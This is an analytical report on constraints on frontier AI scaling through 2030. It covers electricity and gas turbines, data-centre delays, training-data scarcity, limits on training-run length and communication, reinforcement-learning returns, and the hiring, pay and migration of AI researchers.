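New gas plants also need turbines. In Wood Mackenzie's scenario of fast data-centre growth, the United States must add 16.4 gigawatts of gas capacity a year through 2035, compared with 4 gigawatts a year from 2023 to 2025. The manufacturer GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that the company expects 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would mean it had effectively sold out through 2032. These orders are better evidence of demand than grid requests, because customers pay part of the price up front. SoftBank has already paid more than half the price of its Ohio equipment. GE Vernova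 is raising its output to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, for customers worldwide.

### Late projects

Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that 30–50% of that year's data-centre projects would be late, compared with 26% in 2025. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, by Sims, reports that the United States was due to add at least 16 gigawatts in 2026, but builders had started on only about 5. If construction takes at least 12 months, the other 11 gigawatts could hardly open that year, so more than half of the planned capacity was probably already late. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50–60% of planned capacity would come online.

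These shares probably overstate the effect on frontier developers. At the end of 2025, newer entrants accounted for 39% of planned American capacity, much of it in a few very large speculative projects, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth*. Only about a third of the total planned capacity was under active development. Companies like Amazon and Microsoft have the money and customers that utilities want. The record for computing capacity at a single site has also kept growing more than threefold a year. Still, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts after long talks about financing and the timing of utility work.

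### Electricians and other trades

The evidence on labour is thinner. ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers* says the United States lacks roughly 439,000 skilled construction workers, an estimate it attributes to Allianz Research. ProLift is a rigging and crane company with a commercial interest in the subject. The estimate also covers construction workers in general, so it cannot show how many electricians data centres lack.

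Wood Mackenzie found that construction costs per megawatt fell in the last quarter of 2025, for the first time in the current boom. This suggests that a shortage of construction workers wasn't the main limit, because builders competing for them would have bid up their pay and costs would have risen fast. But builders were also fitting more computing into each square foot, which may have hidden a rise in wages.

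AI companies can afford to pay construction workers more. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including construction labour. Spending another $2 billion per gigawatt on crews would raise the total by less than 5%. Higher pay would draw electricians away from houses, factories and power lines, but it would not quickly increase the number of electricians, because an American apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. People who start now will qualify in 2030 or 2031. Until then, labour shortages will probably delay smaller builders more than the richest ones.

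### Local opposition

Goldman Sachs counted 86 data centre projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. About 700 American data centres were under construction in July, according to Fierce Network's *About 700 data centers are being built in U.S*. The two counts cover different sets of projects, since opponents often stop a data centre before construction starts.

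Opposition to data centres has grown with the industry. Residents and activists blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion over two years, according to the research firm Data Center Watch, cited in Exponent (2025). That is small next to the $413 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital projects in 2025 alone, according to Quartz, but opposition now affects some of the largest sites. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI's Stargate programme. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects it financially if events outside its control delay or end the project, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and permitting delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan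 in doubt.

Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute, because all customers share the cost of new lines and plants. Henrico County in Virginia asked its staff and schools to use less electricity after a 24.9% rate increase. The November midterm elections may have made matters worse for developers. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity face new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Much of that capacity is probably speculative, like other planned capacity, but even a serious developer cannot overcome a county's opposition with money alone.

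### On-site gas

Developers who cannot get a grid connection in time can generate their own power. xAI ran gas generators at its first Colossus site in Memphis while it waited for a larger supply from the grid. American connection pipelines now include more than 90 gigawatts of generation beside data centres. Wood Mackenzie thinks many of these projects will fail because only the richest and most experienced companies can manage them.

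Electricity from new gas plants costs more than the market price, but the difference is a small share of an AI data centre's yearly cost. In Texas, electricity sells for $30–40 per megawatt-hour, and new gas plants need $78–100 to be worth building. For a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year, the difference is $0.3–0.6 billion, or 5–9% of its yearly cost. If a company installed its chips and then waited a year for power, it would lose about $6 billion in depreciation alone.

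The turbine backlog limits how much gas-fired capacity the United States can add by 2030. If it keeps adding 4 gigawatts a year from 2027, it will gain 16 gigawatts by the end of 2030, counting both on-site and grid-connected plants. At Wood Mackenzie's 16.4 gigawatts a year, it would gain 66. The total will probably fall between those figures, since manufacturers are expanding but cannot quadruple American deliveries immediately.

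ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb* explains that AI computing can also damage the engines and turbines that power it, because thousands of chips can start or stop work together and suddenly change the demand for electricity. Batteries can absorb these changes, but they must respond very quickly and they wear out early in this role. BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site gas plants announced so far would add greenhouse gas emissions equal to 10% of the American power sector's 2025 total. Many owners describe these plants as temporary, but they may find it profitable to keep running them after a grid connection arrives.

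### Flexible demand and batteries

Data centres could also promise to use less power when the grid is under strain. Demand reaches its peak during only a small number of hours each year, and PJM buys capacity to cover those hours. If a gigawatt data centre shut down for them and PJM excused it from the capacity charge, it would come out ahead as long as the shutdowns were short:

break-even hours = yearly capacity charge ÷ hourly cost of the data centre = $119 million ÷ $0.8 million ≈ 150

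That is less than 2% of the year. Six or seven gigawatts of data centres on such terms would remove the whole shortfall in PJM's July auction. Operators can save a training run's progress and pause it, but a site that serves customers would have to move their requests elsewhere or fail to serve them. A profitable site would also lose more than its costs, so its break-even point would come sooner.

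Regulators have begun to allow this. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, ordered PJM to offer new services to customers beside power plants (Mondaq, *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*). One lets them draw whatever power is available until the grid upgrades they need are complete. In June 2026 FERC told the other grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large customers (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). But in October it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large customers who do not add new generation to match their demand, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection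 plan*, 2026). Wood Mackenzie says that grid operators and data-centre owners regard interruptible service as a stopgap until full service is available.

Batteries could let a data centre draw less power from the grid without stopping work, at least for a few hours. The United States installed 4.6 gigawatts of utility-scale storage in the third quarter of 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Big Tech turns to solar and storage to bypass grid bottlenecks* (2026). At that rate, it would add over 70 gigawatts in four years, though data centres would get only part of it. The batteries also need a source of power to charge them, and solar panels beside the site are the quickest to build. Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion for the developer Intersect Power partly for this reason. Still, BloombergNEF finds that renewables have played an extremely limited role in on-site supply so far, because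 they need more land than gas and cannot run on demand.

### Training across several sites

A developer can also split a training run among data centres in different places, so that no single utility has to supply all the power. Google DeepMind has trained Gemini models across more than one metropolitan area, and Google has reportedly built clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites need fast fibre links, and communication between them takes time.

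OpenAI's planned New Mexico site and existing Abilene site would together have about 2.6 gigawatts for computing, or 3.1–3.6 including cooling. That is close to the bottom of EPRI's range for 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates suggest that spreading a training run across the United States raises the limit that electricity sets on its size by a factor of two to seven. But spreading a run does not increase the total supply of electricity, so a developer would still face shortages if every region had too few power plants.

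### Connections or electricity

Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for AI and that the difficulty is connecting data centres and power plants to the grid. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. He blames a first-come, first-served queue and rules that give no credit to applicants who could cover their own power needs for short periods.

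For most of the year, American power plants have plenty of spare capacity for data centres. EPRI's figures imply that Americans use about 460 gigawatts on average, while their plants have a capacity of around 1,300. Not all of those plants can run at any given moment, and demand peaks at about 830 gigawatts. The spare capacity is also not always where developers want to build. Faster connections and flexible contracts would let them use more of it within a few years.

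The argument is weaker for PJM later in the decade. PJM has missed its region-wide target twice, and speeding up grid connections for data centres would add demand without adding power plants. Speeding up connections for power plants would help more, but their owners would still have to wait for turbines and would need higher prices to justify building.

Electricity seems more likely to affect where and when the leading developers build than to stop them from building. They can pay for gas, accept power interruptions and spread training across regions. A 4- or 5-gigawatt training run in 2030 seems achievable on current plans, and would be enough for roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. A 16-gigawatt run would need several times the power of any site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, and developers would have to order the equipment soon.

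## Limits inside a training run: time, data and communication

A developer with enough money, chips and electricity for a training run must still finish it before the model is out of date, find enough useful data and keep thousands of chips working together. More spending only partly solves these problems.

### How long a run can usefully last

Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The limit on this growth comes from the newer chips and algorithms that a long run misses. Suppose a company has a fixed release date and must use whatever chips and methods exist when training begins. Epoch assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so waiting a month makes each remaining day of training about 12% more productive. In a 12-month run the lost month is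 only 8% of the time, so the company should wait. In a six-month run it is 17%, so the company should start at once. The gain and the loss balance at

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, so EPRI's limit of 14 or 15 months is at its upper end. Faster research would shorten the limit. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, any run longer than 4.6 months would be wasteful.

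If the recent trend continued, training runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, but they may never get that long. Epoch AI cites reports from 2025 that frontier runs had settled at about two months. One possible reason is that, by the same calculation, a 4.3-month run delivers 82% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run for half the chip time, after subtracting the progress a company forgoes by starting early.

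If runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more and better chips. The table divides run length out of two estimates of the trend, the older of which comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018:

| Trend | Yearly growth in compute | Part from longer runs | Growth without it | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 46-fold instead of 125-fold |
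| Since 2018 | 4.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold | 20-fold instead of 73-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of growth in the older estimate and a fifth in the newer one. To compensate, developers would have to multiply the number of chips in a run by 2.6 each year, compared with 1.69 in the older estimate.

### The supply of text

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer gets the best model for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

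In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, while the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. Its estimates of available text ranged from 100 trillion tokens in existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private data included. With 500 trillion tokens, developers could train a model with up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP before running out of text, and Epoch expected them to reach that point in about five years. A year later it thought they could exhaust public text before 2027, because datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year.

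The forum post that forecast much slower compute growth after 2028 argues that text will run out sooner because of sparse models. A sparse model passes each token through only some of its parameters, called the active ones. This saves compute, but the post cites experiments in which the best sparse models needed more tokens per active parameter than ordinary (dense) models did: three times as many if an eighth of the parameters were active, and six times as many if a thirty-second were. Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter best for its dense Llama 3 model, so the post suggests 240 for a very sparse one:

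| Training compute, in FLOP | Tokens for a dense model (20 per parameter) | Tokens for a very sparse model (240 per active parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 580 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

The figures in the right-hand column are rough because they come from multiplying results from separate experiments. A developer can also train on fewer tokens than is ideal and accept a somewhat worse model for the same compute.

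Text is even scarcer in some languages. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets.

### Repeating text and generating more

Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. But much web text is not worth using at all, and the makers of FineWeb, a public dataset, discarded about 85% of theirs. If developers kept 15% of Epoch's 500 trillion tokens and used it four times, they would have the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens. That would be enough to train a dense model with about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP or a very sparse one with about 2 × 10²⁷. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest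 runs passed the lower figure in mid-2026 and will pass the higher one around the end of 2027.

Better methods can get more out of repeated data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a small fixed dataset with no limit on compute. They raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, to 30 times the usual level, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, they matched what their baseline would have achieved with about five times as many. They then trained a single model, an eighth the size of the combination, that kept 83% of the benefit of combining.

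However, repetition takes time. A model in training adjusts its parameters once per batch of tokens, and these steps have to happen one after another. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches delay the point at which a model starts to memorise repeated text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens, choosing the right batch size raised the useful number of passes from 8 to 20, and other changes raised it to 32. But smaller batches also mean more steps. Min's extrapolation suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens would need over 20 years to get nearly the full benefit. Developers with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept less of the benefit. The experiments also used at most 3 billion distinct tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier run, so the gains at full scale are uncertain.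 *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that even the Chinchilla law fits poorly when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

Models can also write new training text. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with code that has to pass tests, because developers can generate many answers and keep the correct ones. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that producing good enough text to train a larger model might take about as much compute as the training itself. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, doubling the amount needed would cause a delay of only about five months. Volume is not a serious obstacle either, since OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. Quality is harder to ensure, because models trained heavily on their own output can get worse and imperfect checks let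 mistakes through.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs far less human text because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers for its R1 model, which generated trillions of tokens of attempts from them. Developers can use their compute this way when text runs short, but the returns diminish.

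Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured those returns on mathematics problems that the model had not trained on. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and a hundred times achieves 99%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

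The ceiling rose from a 52% success rate to 61% when one part of the calculation was done with more precise numbers, and it was higher for larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learned more from the same amount of compute, in tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Since pretraining produces those larger models, a shortage of text could eventually reduce the returns to reinforcement learning too.

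Developers also need a supply of suitable tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on about 53,000 problems. Their method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. As models improve, developers must keep finding harder tasks whose answers they can check.

DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so reinforcement learning compute could grow 27-fold before matching pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. That period should be ending about now, although METR's time horizons show no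 slowdown yet.

Longer tasks add another delay. If an agent takes ten hours over each attempt, a 100-day run has time for only 240 consecutive attempts. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when the model being trained was up to eight updates ahead of the version that had made the attempts. At eight updates every ten hours, the run could make about 1,900 updates, roughly a quarter of the number in their longest run. Developers can run more attempts in parallel, but that gives each update more data without making updates more frequent.

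### Why more chips eventually wait for data

Chips in a training run must exchange results many times in every step. Some hold copies of the model and process different parts of the batch, and they must combine their results before the next step. Others hold different layers of the model, or share the work within a layer, and pass results back and forth during the step. Splitting a run over more chips gives each one less arithmetic, but the exchanges do not shrink in proportion. Inside each chip, data movement also shrinks more slowly than arithmetic. Multiplying two *d* × *d* tables of numbers takes about 2*d*³ operations and moves about 3*d*² numbers to or from memory, so halving *d* cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold. When the pieces get small enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data instead of computing.

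Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that data movement would significantly lower chip utilization in three-month training runs larger than about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which explains their work, puts the threshold at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach that threshold in late 2027.

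Epoch AI also describes a "latency wall" at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which no number of chips can overcome. Each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds. With four exchanges for each of 120 layers, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months is long enough for about 1.8 billion steps. If each step processes 4 million tokens and the model needs 20 tokens per parameter,

largest model = 1.8 billion × 4 million ÷ 20 ≈ 360 trillion parameters

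which Epoch rounds to 400 trillion. On the same trend, training runs would not reach this size until early 2032.

### Larger batches and distant sites

The easiest way to raise both limits is to process more tokens in each step by using a larger batch. Up to a point called the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond it, the savings diminish, as *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) explains. Researchers disagree about how quickly the critical batch size grows with the scale of training. Under one of the faster estimates, the scale at which training starts to use chips poorly rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

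Experiments in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) support the more optimistic view. They compared optimisers, the procedures that turn a batch's results into changes to the parameters. Large batches made training worse with the standard optimiser, AdamW, but with Muon and SOAP, quality held up at batches of up to 100 million tokens, 25 times the size in Epoch's latency calculation. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, so a frontier model could behave differently. Sparse models are somewhat easier to train with large batches, because each token goes to only a few groups of parameters. If a model uses 8 of its 256 groups for each token, each group processes only about 3% of the batch. But sparse models need more text, and Min's results favour small batches when developers repeat text, so a shortage of text makes the communication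 problem harder.

Training across distant sites also depends on batch size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 23 sites, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step would take about 4.8 seconds. The sites would need less than a quarter of a second to combine their results, adding at most five days to the run. The network would raise construction costs by less than 1%. The plan depends on that batch size, which Epoch extrapolated from much smaller runs. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batches, of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, about as long as the exchange between sites. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the signal's trip round the network would take 24 milliseconds, or 9% of the computation time.

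Sites can also exchange results less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a method in which each site trains for many steps on its own before the sites average their changes. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the average less useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a newer version of DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, and matched the quality of training in one place. That model is far smaller than a frontier one. The shift to reinforcement learning and generated text helps more immediately, because sites can produce attempts and text separately and need to exchange data much less often.

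### Which limit could bind before 2030

Limits on run length will probably slow compute growth first, if they have not already. Starting from Grok 4, fivefold annual growth would produce a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2028. If runs stopped getting longer, that would happen in autumn 2029 on the newer trend or late 2030 on the older one. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 could therefore still hold, but there would be little room for delays in chips or power.

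A shortage of good text probably already affects pretraining and should get worse before 2030. It is unlikely to cap total compute, because developers can use the rest for generated text and reinforcement learning, but it could limit what that compute achieves. Developers have good substitutes for human text in programming and mathematics, but weaker ones for work that computers cannot check. Communication looks like a less serious limit. The largest runs may lose some efficiency from 2027 or 2028, but they would not reach the latency wall this decade even on the fastest trend. Of the three limits, data seems the most likely to hold back capabilities before 2030, mainly in work that calls for judgment.

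## The supply of AI researchers and engineers

Developers need specialists to choose training data, invent better methods and keep thousands of chips working in sync, and they compete hard to hire them. The supply of these specialists is harder to measure than the supply of chips or power because job titles are a poor guide to ability and most companies do not publish how many researchers they employ.

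### Which skills are scarce

Few people have led a frontier training run. They decide how large to make the model, what data to train it on and which ideas from small experiments to include. Good decisions raise algorithmic efficiency, and a mistake can waste weeks of time on a very expensive cluster. People can learn much of this from papers, but they find out which ideas still work at full scale only by working on frontier runs, which only a handful of companies carry out.

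Cluster engineers write the software that divides work among the chips, find faulty equipment and restart the training run when something fails. Their work increases physical compute rather than algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a cluster averages 35% of its chips' rated speed over a 100-day run. Raising that to 40% would give 14% more computation from the same chips in the same time, or finish the same run about 12 days sooner. Universities can teach only part of this work because they have no clusters as large as those used to train frontier models.

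The wider machine-learning workforce can train and adapt models but has not worked at frontier scale. Frontier companies employ such people to run experiments, prepare data and build products. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 220,000 top AI authors and inventors in the United States, 42% of them with doctorates. Universities can expand this group only slowly, because most students who begin a doctorate in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s. Chinese universities introduced undergraduate AI programmes only in 2019, according to China Daily's *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge*.

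Chinese hiring data show that AI talent is scarce in some specialties but not in others. The recruitment platform Maimai had more than eleven times as many new AI job postings in September 2025 as a year earlier, yet candidates still outnumbered openings, according to Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025). For search algorithm engineers, however, there were five openings for every two candidates, Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* reports.

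### Headcounts and job postings

Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, collected headcounts from company statements, news reports and market-research firms, then extended the trends. He also repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's data, which rely on news reports alone:

| Company | Staff in autumn 2025 | Yearly growth | Staff in July 2030 on that trend | Yearly growth, Epoch AI data | Staff in 2030, Epoch AI data |
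|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0-fold | 210,000 | 1.7-fold | 37,000 |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4-fold | 160,000 | 3-fold | 360,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4-fold | 30,000 | – | – |

One set of figures for OpenAI has been about twice as high as the other since the end of 2023, and Heninger does not know why. The lower figures are probably more accurate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher ones, and Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the company's total staff at 4,000.

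Anthropic's IPO documents give firmer numbers. Its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At that rate, 2.7-fold a year, the company would have about 11,000 people in July 2027, which matches Heninger's trend. Growth was faster when the company was small. It went from 85 people to 300 during 2023, as Pasricha reported at the time in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and then to about 950 in less than a year. Chief executive Dario Amodei then slowed hiring to protect quality, saying that "talent density beats talent mass", according to Contrary Research.

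Total headcount exaggerates the growth in research staff, because both Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring heavily in sales. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the roles that developers were advertising in early March. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work accounted for 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. These shares are a rough guide to hiring, since a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and some engineering jobs that involve training models are probably counted outside research.

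The postings also show where companies need specialists to get around other limits. OpenAI had 21 openings for people to work on its own chips. Anthropic wanted engineers to oversee data-centre design, and researchers to build the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

### Staff costs beside compute

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, about 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two-thirds of that was share-based pay. The company can afford this because its revenue has grown much faster than its headcount. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the past 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

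The next table compares staff costs with total spending on compute. Epoch AI took the figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' listing documents. The figure for Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 comes from Hindustan Times.

| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Staff cost as share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | $72 million | 38% |
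| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | $48 million | 27% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $3.1 billion | 35% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | $1.7 billion | about 17% |

The figures here understate the cost of Anthropic's staff. At the end of June, the company had promised employees restricted shares that would add another $23.7 billion in accounting expense, which it did not have to start recording until it went public. It expects to record this expense over an average of 2.1 years, or about $11 billion a year. Adding a quarter of that annual amount would have brought staff costs in the third quarter to about 45% of compute costs.

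Shares also dominate pay at OpenAI. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* cites an average of about $1.5 million in shares per employee. For 4,000 people, that is $6 billion, or 18% of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026).

### What high pay shows

Pay for the most sought-after researchers jumped in 2025, when Meta tried to hire them from its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million, though nobody had accepted at that point. Infobae reports that pay for top researchers has risen 50% since 2022 and sometimes exceeds $10 million a year. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, the average pay package doubled from about $1.5 million in 2024 to $3.1 million in 2025. Average headcount there also doubled, from 55 to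 110, so the increase did not come only from raises for existing staff.

It is less clear whether pay has kept rising since. Anthropic's personnel costs fell from $1.857 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.711 billion in the third, although the company was still growing. If it hired at a steady rate, its third-quarter cost per employee was about 30% higher than a year earlier but more than 25% lower than in the previous quarter. Share awards can make these figures fluctuate sharply, so one fall does not establish a trend.

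AI companies have continued to compete for senior researchers. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Moves like this can raise pay throughout the industry without increasing the number of researchers in it.

High pay shows that companies value these people, but it does not prove that few others could do the work. Anthropic's compute bill is running at close to $40 billion a year, or about $7.5 million per employee. An engineer who makes that compute 1% more productive saves about $400 million a year, enough to pay for about 300 average employees. Meta's reported bonus of $100 million is only 0.07% of the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026. With so much money at stake, it makes sense to pay much more for someone slightly better than the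 next candidate, even if that candidate is excellent. Pay at the top would therefore rise with compute budgets even if the supply of able people grew quickly.

Some of the money also reflects how well the companies did after people joined. At the end of June, holders of Anthropic's stock options could have bought shares at an average of $2.89 each and gained a total of $98 billion, based on the company's estimate of the shares' value. Anthropic did not have to offer its early employees that much to recruit them. Rivals may also pay for what a researcher knows about another company's methods, and that knowledge loses value as more companies learn it.

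Pay for less famous researchers and engineers would be better evidence of a general shortage. If companies could not find enough capable people, they would have to raise that pay and accept less experienced applicants. The published averages do not isolate pay for this group because they combine star researchers with sales staff.

### Migration and visas

American developers depend on people from other countries. *China's AI Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a large share of top American technical talent as foreign-born. The number of newcomers appears to have fallen steeply. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone.

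An increase in people leaving may account for part of the fall, because the chart in the full Stanford HAI report shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow into the United States peaked at 325 in 2022 and was 26 in 2025, still the highest of any country in the dataset. India had the lowest net flow, at −17, and Canada went from strong inflows around 2020 to −7.

These numbers are 12-month rolling averages, so they probably count people per month. If so, migration added about 3,900 people to the American pool in 2022, less than 2% of its present size, and only about 310 in 2025. But the dataset probably misses much of migration's effect. It tracks people who have already produced visible AI work, so it may not count students who come to the United States for a doctorate and first publish there. It also excludes talent in China, one of the largest sources of AI researchers.

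American visa policy became stricter during this period. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. The fee came too late in the year to explain most of 2025's decline. It is also a minor expense for Anthropic, whose average employee costs about $322,000 a quarter. Start-ups find it much harder to pay, and they employ many people whom frontier developers might later hire. Outright bans would affect the largest companies more than the fee does. In 2026 The Information reported concern at OpenAI and elsewhere about a crackdown on foreign AI talent.

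China's own pool of AI researchers is growing. Researchers there contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 34 the year before, while the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024. Chinese employers are also looking for more AI workers. Average monthly AI job postings on the recruitment site Boss Zhipin grew 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026).

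A researcher who stays in China instead of moving to California still adds to the world's supply of talent, but will usually have fewer chips to work with. Lower migration could therefore slow progress at the frontier somewhat, even if the number of researchers worldwide kept growing.

### The case for a talent limit

Those who expect a talent shortage argue that money cannot buy experience quickly. Frontier developers can hire thousands of programmers in a year, but only people who have worked on large training runs can pass on that experience. Anthropic's growth shows how thinly a company can spread its experienced staff. At most 18% of its employees in September 2026 had been there at the end of 2024, and if it hired steadily, nearly two-thirds had joined in the preceding 12 months.

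Suppose each experienced leader can train one more every two years while doing their own work. The number of leaders would then grow about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for Anthropic's total staff. Newcomers would still be useful, but each leader would have to supervise more of them, and eventually hiring would do little to speed up research.

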